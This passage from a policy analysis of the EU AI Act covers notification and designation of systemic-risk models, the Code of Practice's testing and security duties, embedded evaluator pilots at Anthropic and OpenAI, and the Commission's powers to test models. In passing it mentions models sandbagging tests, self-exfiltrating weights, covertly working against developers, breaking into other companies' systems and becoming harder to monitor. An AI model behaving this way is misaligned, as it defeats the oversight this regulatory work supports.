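A provider has to make its case with the notification, which may be before training, when it has only a forecast of how the model will perform. If the model then turns out worse than planned, the Act gives the provider no explicit right to submit the actual results. The Commission could presumably still consider them, and it would be sensible to say so in the guidelines.

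### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also put a model in the class itself. If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model but did not, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. It can also designate a model that was never above the threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It has been able to make both kinds of designation since 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine providers.

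| How the model enters the class | When the extra duties start | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies | When the model passes the threshold | Arguments sent with the notification |
| The Commission designates it after the provider failed to notify | When the model passed the threshold, so before the decision | Article 52 provides no reassessment |
| The Commission designates it on the Annex XIII criteria | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

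A provider gains no legal advantage by failing to notify the Commission, because the duties apply from the same date either way. It also risks a fine for not notifying, up to the usual maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A request for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. Better models from competitors would probably count, because the test compares a model with others. A complaint that the Commission misread the original benchmarks would not, because it raises nothing new. A company can take that complaint to the EU courts, where it can challenge any Commission decision addressed to it.

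Under the Act, the Commission "shall take the request into account and may decide to reassess", so it must consider the request but need not reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider of a model designated on 1 March 2027 could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again on 1 June 2028, by which time the model would be well behind the leading ones.

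### How notification differs from a licence and from the high-risk database

A provider that must notify the Commission of an AI model does not need its approval to release the model. The provider does not have to wait for a reply, and the Commission's silence has no legal effect. If a company releases a model without notifying, the breach is the failure to notify rather than the release. Under a licensing system, by contrast, such as the EU's for new medicines, a product stays off the market until an authority approves it.

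The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate with it informally during training, partly so that they can release on time. A cautious company might delay a release until the Office had no more questions, which would look a bit like licensing. But the company would still be free to release the model, and the Commission would have to use its enforcement powers to restrict or withdraw it.

The EU database for high-risk AI systems is separate and covers products, not models. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, a provider has to make sure that it meets the Act's requirements and enter it in the database, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Registration depends on the system's use rather than its model's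 capability, so a hiring tool built on a weak model still has to be registered. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own frontier model will have to notify the Commission about the model and register the tool.

### The public list

The last paragraph of Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The paragraph has applied since August 2025 but sets no deadline for publishing the list.

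The Commission's main pages about these rules contain no such list. In October 2026 its Article 52 page linked to the guidelines but not to a list, and the page on submitting notifications has none either. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, another Commission page, mentions that the AI Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but names no models. None of these pages reports a designation, so any claim that the Commission has listed or designated a particular model needs a Commission source.

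At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The AI Office evidently has its own list of providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU and who is therefore well placed to know, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties, so the Office must have already decided which providers belonged in that group.

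The Commission may have delayed publishing the list because providers have claimed trade secrets, or because it wants to settle disputed cases first. Its records may also lack many older models, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. A list published today could look strange if it left out GPT-4. Still, an incomplete list with a note about older models would be more useful than none.

Companies that build on other people's models have the greatest need to know which models are officially in the systemic-risk class. Whether a heavily modified model enters that class can depend on whether the original was in it, and modifiers currently have to ask the original provider or guess. Researchers also have to guess. When the Irish research group AIAL checked which providers had published the required summaries of their training data, it assumed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol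 both had systemic risk because they were large, leading models. That inference is very likely right, but it isn't an official classification.

### Checking what providers declare

Notification depends on providers calculating their own compute use and reporting it honestly. Three nonprofits raised this concern in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

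Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that what counts as "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. This is only partly true of notification, because the law sets a numerical threshold that providers cannot change. But providers do decide how to count, for example whether a model they trained along the way was merely "auxiliary", and near the threshold such choices can determine whether they have to notify the Commission.

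Nobody outside the Commission can tell how many providers have failed to notify. The nearest comparison is the training-data summaries that every provider must publish. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of them in August and estimated that another 20 were overdue. It found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The figure of 20 is preliminary, and a company that neglects a public summary may still send a confidential notification. Even so, perfect compliance with the less visible duty to notify would be surprising.

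Large, well-known developers have little reason to lie about compute. Their best models are widely known to be in the class, so a false declaration would risk a fine for no benefit. The doubtful cases are models close to the threshold and models from companies with no office in Europe, and several checks could help with these.

If providers had to report both estimates, as Erben and colleagues wanted, the Commission could check the estimate based on the model against the one based on the chips. Suppose the company in the example had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Its 16,384 chips ran for 31 days, so they would have averaged only 21% of their peak speed, and the company would need to explain why. However, both sets of figures come from the provider. Cloud bills and electricity records are better evidence because other companies hold copies.

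Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so estimating its training compute only requires finding out how much data it was trained on. A dense model with 400 billion parameters passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Meta used more than three times that many for Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer who claims that a model of this size is below the threshold is implying that it was trained on unusually little data.

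Erben and colleagues suggested looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This can catch large understatements but not small ones, because estimates from benchmark scores are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also falsely flag an efficiently trained model such as DeepSeek-V2, so a high score is only a reason to ask questions.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's records of the run. This would be much stronger evidence than a declaration, but someone would also have to track who owns the chips. Most of the largest clusters are outside the EU, so the Commission could hardly set this up by itself.

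For now, the most practical check is probably that someone could report a false declaration. A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom could know that a declared figure is wrong. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. The Commission can also demand the documents behind a declaration.

### Confidentiality and burden

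An early notification contains commercially sensitive information. A competitor who learned in February that a company was about to start a run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate the size of its next model and roughly when to expect it. The European Commission says it is legally required to protect trade secrets and other confidential data it obtains through its supervision, and EU SEND is meant to keep the documents safe in transit. This answer is reasonable as long as the Commission keeps its own systems secure. The risk is also smaller because the basic notification contains so little information.

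Contesting the classification exposes more information, because providers are advised to hand over the model's architecture and training methods, the details AI companies most want to keep secret. Some may prefer to accept the extra duties. The Commission could reduce the problem by giving more weight to benchmark results, which it can check without knowing how the provider built the model.

Confidentiality is a weaker argument against the public list. Once a model is on sale, an entry would reveal little except that its compute is above 10^25 FLOP, which outsiders can often work out, or that the Commission has designated it. Listing an unreleased model could give away a company's plans, but the Commission could wait for the release before adding the model.

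Notifying takes little work, since developers already track their chip use and notify once per model, not once per version. Providers just below the threshold perhaps have the most tedious task, because they must keep a running total for as long as they keep training the model. Providers mostly object to the cost of the risk assessments, testing and protection against theft that a model in the class needs. A simpler notification form would not reduce that cost, which depends on where the threshold is and how much testing the Commission expects.

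## The tests developers must run

Most of the costs that providers object to come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces. It gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it
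- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties bind every provider in the class, but they are very general. Article 55 specifies no test, pass mark or minimum number of testers. Recital 114 of the Act adds that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and that testing can be internal or external. A company that tests its model only with its own staff can therefore comply with the Act.

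"Security testing" can mean testing what harm a model can do, for example by having it attack a practice network, or testing how well the company protects the model, for example by hiring people to try to steal its weights. Article 55 explicitly requires the first kind but only implies the second, because the cybersecurity duty doesn't mention tests. A thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so a model that can do more harm needs better protection.

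The "standardised protocols" in the first duty barely exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, says technical standards for testing the most capable models are lacking. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

### What the Code adds

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. Its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the group of independent experts who drafted the chapter. The requirements below apply only to companies that have signed it.

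A signatory first writes a company-wide policy called a Safety and Security Framework. It sets out how the company will test its models, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as models improve, and when it expects a model to reach the next level of danger. METR (2025) published a template with sample wording. The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

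The framework must also name who is responsible for risk. One way to comply includes appointing a senior executive to monitor risk who does not also run research or product development. The same commitment in the Code covers the resources for this work and the company's risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the rules on responsibility as the part of this commitment most in need of clarification and provides a detailed checklist for them.

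**The risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

A developer must also look for other risks, such as those to democratic processes or privacy, but it can conclude that these are not systemic for its model.

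Testers have to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, with similar tools. They should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and suitable qualifications for testers include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. In principle, these standards address many of the problems that make ordinary benchmark scores unreliable.

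For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. The chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk.

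### One model and the risk of cyberattacks

The notification example, in which a company told the Commission on 22 February 2027 about a model it planned to release on 1 July, shows how these steps fit together. The tiers and test results here are invented, but the steps and deadlines come from the chapter.

The company has until 22 March to approve its framework, which has three tiers for cyberattacks.

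| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a skilled attacker work faster | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Lets a beginner break into a poorly defended network | Filters on requests and answers |
| 3 | Breaks into a well-defended network without help in at least half of its attempts | Full access only for vetted customers; stronger protection of the weights |

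The company's previous model was in tier 1. For the new one, staff write scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital. They also study past attacks and what competitors' models can do. During training in March, they run quick automated tests at points set in advance. These tests don't have to meet the full standards, but a surprising result should lead to a closer look. That month, the company also opens a public call for outside evaluators, which lasts 20 business days.

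The full evaluation takes place in May. The company's testers build a practice network, give hacking tools to a version of the model without refusal training, and let it attack the network 20 times. It succeeds six times, or 30%, which is below the 50% line for tier 3. But with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The company can't rule out tier 3, so it runs 100 attempts. The model succeeds in 30 of them, which narrows the range to between 21% and 40%.

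The outside evaluators then write better software for the model, and it succeeds in 46 of 100 attempts, with a plausible range of 36% to 56%. The second result is a better guide to the danger because real attackers could write similar software. With a sensible safety margin, the company has to treat the model as tier 3.

The company can still release the model, but it restricts full access to vetted customers and adds the filters. It then has to test these safeguards, for instance by having experts look for wordings that get past the filters. If they find any, the company fixes the filters and tests again. With the safeguards in place, it must also repeat the whole assessment, estimate how likely and severe the remaining harm is, and decide whether that is acceptable.

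The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must include the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. The random samples let the Office see whether the model failed at a task or the test software broke.

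The report is due by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send it up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The Office may therefore first see the evidence after customers have started using the model.

### After release

The company must keep looking for signs of misuse, for example in user reports and known malware. It must update the Model Report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an update every six months. If a planned change would trigger an update, such as giving the model new tools, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

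The developer must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The chapter doesn't give outsiders who test a model before release a similar right to publish.

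The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The two-day report covers basic facts, and a full analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are in the voluntary Code, but the law requires companies to report "without undue delay".

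### Protecting the weights

The Code's security rules begin with a "Security Goal", in which the company names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include criminals and other non-state groups, insiders, and the model itself if it might copy its own weights to an outside computer. The Code describes a non-state group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no initial access to the company.

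The security measures are mostly standard for a company with valuable secrets. They include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every copy, limiting access to the weights, and running background checks on staff who have it. Companies also run models in isolated environments and check training data for tampering. To test these measures, they hire people to attack their networks, pay outsiders who report flaws, and have independent experts review their security if they lack the expertise themselves.

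The minimum is probably too low for the most capable models, whose weights a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. A company must also consider "other expected threat actors", which could include governments, but the company decides which ones to expect.

Models that are less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download are also exempt. This is sensible in principle, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. However, if open-weight models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, a leading closed model could qualify within months of its release. The exemption doesn't specify whether a model must be worse in every field, and open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. A cautious company would keep protecting its model until the free one was better at dangerous tasks too. The Article 55 duty to ensure adequate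 cybersecurity has no such exemption.

### When outsiders have to test

The Code is stricter than the Act on outside testing. With two exceptions, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk.

The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially add to the risk. The company must also know of no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous. The reference can be a model that has already been through the full process, or one released before the Code's publication in July 2025. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify.

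The second exception applies if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exception in its Model Report. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Its members would benefit from a generous reading of this exception, but the shortage is plausible, especially in a new field such as testing for manipulation. A company as large as OpenAI would have difficulty using the exception, since OpenAI signed up four outside groups in autumn 2026.

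Under the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, signatories would have ensured "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and other outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The draft left it unclear how much testing was "sufficient". The final text drops the Office as a tester and adds the exceptions, but it is much more specific about the access, time and information that evaluators need.

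Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) supported outside testing. Between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These figures are good evidence of expert opinion, but they do not measure how much audits reduce risk.

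Under the final Code, companies choose their own evaluators and do not need the AI Office to approve them. The think tank interface wanted the Office to accredit evaluators, an arrangement similar to the register of vetted testers in Spain's October 2023 sketch. Accreditation would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator. It would also take staff time, and strict criteria could reduce the already small supply of evaluators.

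### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies in August 2026 that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter affects them only if they have a model in the systemic-risk class. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

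Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code of practice, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta had not signed any of the code by 30 July 2026.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same four duties. It has more freedom to choose its methods, but under Article 55 it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the company is less certain than a signatory that it complies. Officials will probably compare its approach with the Code, which the Commission has accepted as adequate. Meta, for example, could argue that its own staff can do all the testing, because the Act allows that, but it would have to show that their tests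 were good enough.

### What companies published in 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the Code in November 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta had a framework even though it had refused to sign the Code.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the outside testing of each company's leading model with the Code's requirements. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same comparison for how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it notes that Anthropic reported using flexible limits on text length in its cyberattack tests. Readers need such details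 to judge whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because the test was too weak to reveal it.

These comparisons are useful but limited evidence of compliance. Four of the eight models were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The institute also had to rely largely on public documents. Under the Code, providers send the full Model Report only to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce risks. They may therefore have run tests that their public documents don't mention.

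Companies have also described their own compliance. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on OpenAI's account of how its safety work fits the Code. Such an account shows which practices a company considers relevant, but it does not replace an outside check.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

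Outside evaluators used to see little more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks that arise earlier in development and risks that depend on a company's procedures. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but its argument is sound. Testing a finished model can't show whether the company's monitoring covers all its uses.

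In autumn 2026, after models broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outsiders access like that of an employee. Both had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The access arrangements follow from these pledges, not from EU law.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had started work under the new terms. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

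The terms had been quite different shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal company report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but didn't block or redact anything.

The first assessment under the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Better access can therefore produce a report that is harder for outsiders to check. The AI Office, unlike the public, can demand documents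 from the company.

**OpenAI.** A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four groups.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
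| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

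Critics pointed out that this was less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained that assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

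The rule on interviews is probably the most serious restriction. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and both judgements seem right.

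OpenAI's four pilots concern whether models behave as intended during training and use inside the company, and none tests mainly for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They could therefore count towards the Code's outside testing for loss of control but would not cover the other three risks. Goodfire's work might not count at all, because the Code requires evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on the company, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

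### Who decides what is safe

In the cyberattack example, the company chose the 50% threshold for tier 3, built the practice network and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Martino Lena criticises the Code for leaving such choices to providers and allowing the choices to be treated as purely technical. Two of her examples come from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. In capability tests, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. OpenAI also found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying on its good intentions as the main safeguard.

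The first choice is cautious, because it may overstate the model's capabilities. The second matters far more. Under the Code, OpenAI should tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning becomes less readable, but there is no set point at which a company has to stop. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore set very different limits and both comply.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that although providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, they have to write it down in advance, which makes it harder to move the limit when a release is close. In the example, the company could not quietly decide in June that tier 3 began at 60%. But it could still change its framework openly, because the chapter allows updates if the company records what it changed and why.

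A provider also can't leave out any of the four risks, and it normally needs outsiders to test a more capable model. It must justify its own limits to the AI Office. Martino Lena writes that signing the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but the Commission says it does not. The Commission could therefore find a signatory's limits too lax to meet Article 55.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider could make that judgement only because Anthropic had written the threshold down. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from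 future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The AI Office could instead set the limits itself, and cyberattacks would be a better place to start than attempts to escape human control. The tests for cyberattacks are more mature, and a regulator could require every provider to include the same few tasks in its tiers. An official limit for escape attempts would be largely guesswork, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape, and good scores may only mean that a model has learned to do well on the tests (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

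Martino Lena makes a more modest proposal, in which the Office would publish a list of the points where providers have to make a judgement, such as how to count refusals, and each provider would state what it chose and why. The Office could then compare companies and question the outliers. This would cost little and would not require agreement on what "safe" means, but the Office would need staff to read the answers. In July 2025, the safety chapter's drafters asked for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, but according to Soares it had 38 a year later.

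## How the Commission can test models itself

Providers run the required tests and judge the results, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check their work itself. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, take the model off the market and fine the provider. These powers range from mild to severe, and the Commission can skip some of them.

### How a case can start

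The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which is a formal warning about a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the provider.

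A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes. "Reason to suspect" is an appropriately low standard of evidence for a warning, but 31 votes are hard to collect quickly from people who mostly have other jobs in universities.

The panel can also seek evidence first. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, if a third of the panel's members agree, it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission then decides whether to send the request.

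The Commission can act on an alert but doesn't have to, and it can also act without one. It might instead start from a serious incident report, a whistleblower's report or a complaint from a company that builds on the model. It opened a channel for such complaints on 31 July, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

### Asking for documents

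Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. A provider's lawyers can answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes.

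The Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company can ignore without being fined, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Commission seems to be taking a similar approach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Act appears stricter, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request.

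Documents can show which tests a provider ran and what it concluded, but not how the model would have performed in a test that nobody ran.

### Getting access to the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model in two situations, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page:

- to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient
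- to investigate systemic risks from a model in the systemic-risk class, particularly after an alert from the panel

In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents national governments, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. If the Office is investigating systemic risk, it can test the model without first asking for documents.

This shortcut is only available for models already classified as having systemic risk. The panel can send an alert about any general-purpose model, including an efficient one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the model isn't already classified this way, the Commission would first have to designate it before testing it for systemic risk, and designation takes time.

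The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did. To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the model it needs, the conditions and the deadline. The regulation names several kinds of access but doesn't explain their purpose, so the right-hand column below gives likely uses.

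| Kind of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) | Run thousands of test questions automatically |
| Model weights | Run their own copy, retrain it or remove its safeguards |
| Source code | Check how the provider's software runs and filters the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | Test the model on the provider's own machines and examine their security |
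| System state | Inspect and change what is happening inside the system while it answers |
| Employee-level access | Use the same tools and model versions as the provider's staff |

The list is not exhaustive. Access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission could hardly demand a model's weights to settle a question about copyright paperwork. The provider must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. For instance, the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot grant access to a model that answers only a few questions an hour.

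Employee-level access may be the most useful to the Commission, because developers often keep a version of the model without refusal training for their own tests. The regulation doesn't mention such versions, but if a developer's staff can use one, the Commission can ask for the same access.

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, because the provider could otherwise read the questions and train its next model on them. This weakens security, since logs help a company notice a theft, and someone who broke into the testers' account would leave fewer traces. The regulation allows the measure only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

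Taking a copy of the weights is riskier still, because if the Commission held copies of several leading models, it would be an attractive target for the intelligence services that developers worry about. Testing on the provider's machines avoids that risk, and it will often be more practical because the largest models need a lot of hardware to run.

The final text keeps the draft regulation's references to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Judging by dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the changes from the draft were small. The draft would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" logging, but the final text only lets it make them "disable" logging. The minimum time for a provider to answer the Commission's preliminary findings rose from 14 to 21 days.

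### Who does the testing

The Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can appoint experts directly from the scientific panel, select them through public procurement, or hold an open call, which may produce a standing list for later cases.

The European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, keep information confidential and maintain suitable security.

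These rules are sensible, but they reduce an already small pool of testers. The agreements that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce made with OpenAI would count against them if the Commission wanted them to evaluate a model in 2027, even one from a company other than OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify a tester for a recent contract, so the Commission has some discretion. It may well have to choose between testers with recent experience of the leading models and testers with no ties to the companies that make them.

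A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. To have it ended, the provider must prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

### Required changes and withdrawal

If testing reveals a problem, the Commission turns to Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measures it can request where "necessary and appropriate":

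- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it

The article calls these "requests", but a provider that doesn't comply can be fined.

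The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties to test models with systemic risk and protect them from theft. If a company has done too little adversarial testing, the Commission apparently can't use this item to require more. It would have to either evaluate the model and find a serious concern, restrict the model, or fine the company. The omission may be a drafting mistake, since the recital in Springlex (2024) refers to enforcing compliance with the obligations in general.

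The third item has no separate condition, so the Commission could restrict a model without evaluating it first. It would still have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, which would be much harder without test results.

A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This will probably be the usual outcome, because it gives the Commission a quick result and saves the provider from a public dispute about whether its model is dangerous. Withdrawal is a strong threat against a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it has little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

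### Fines and the provider's rights

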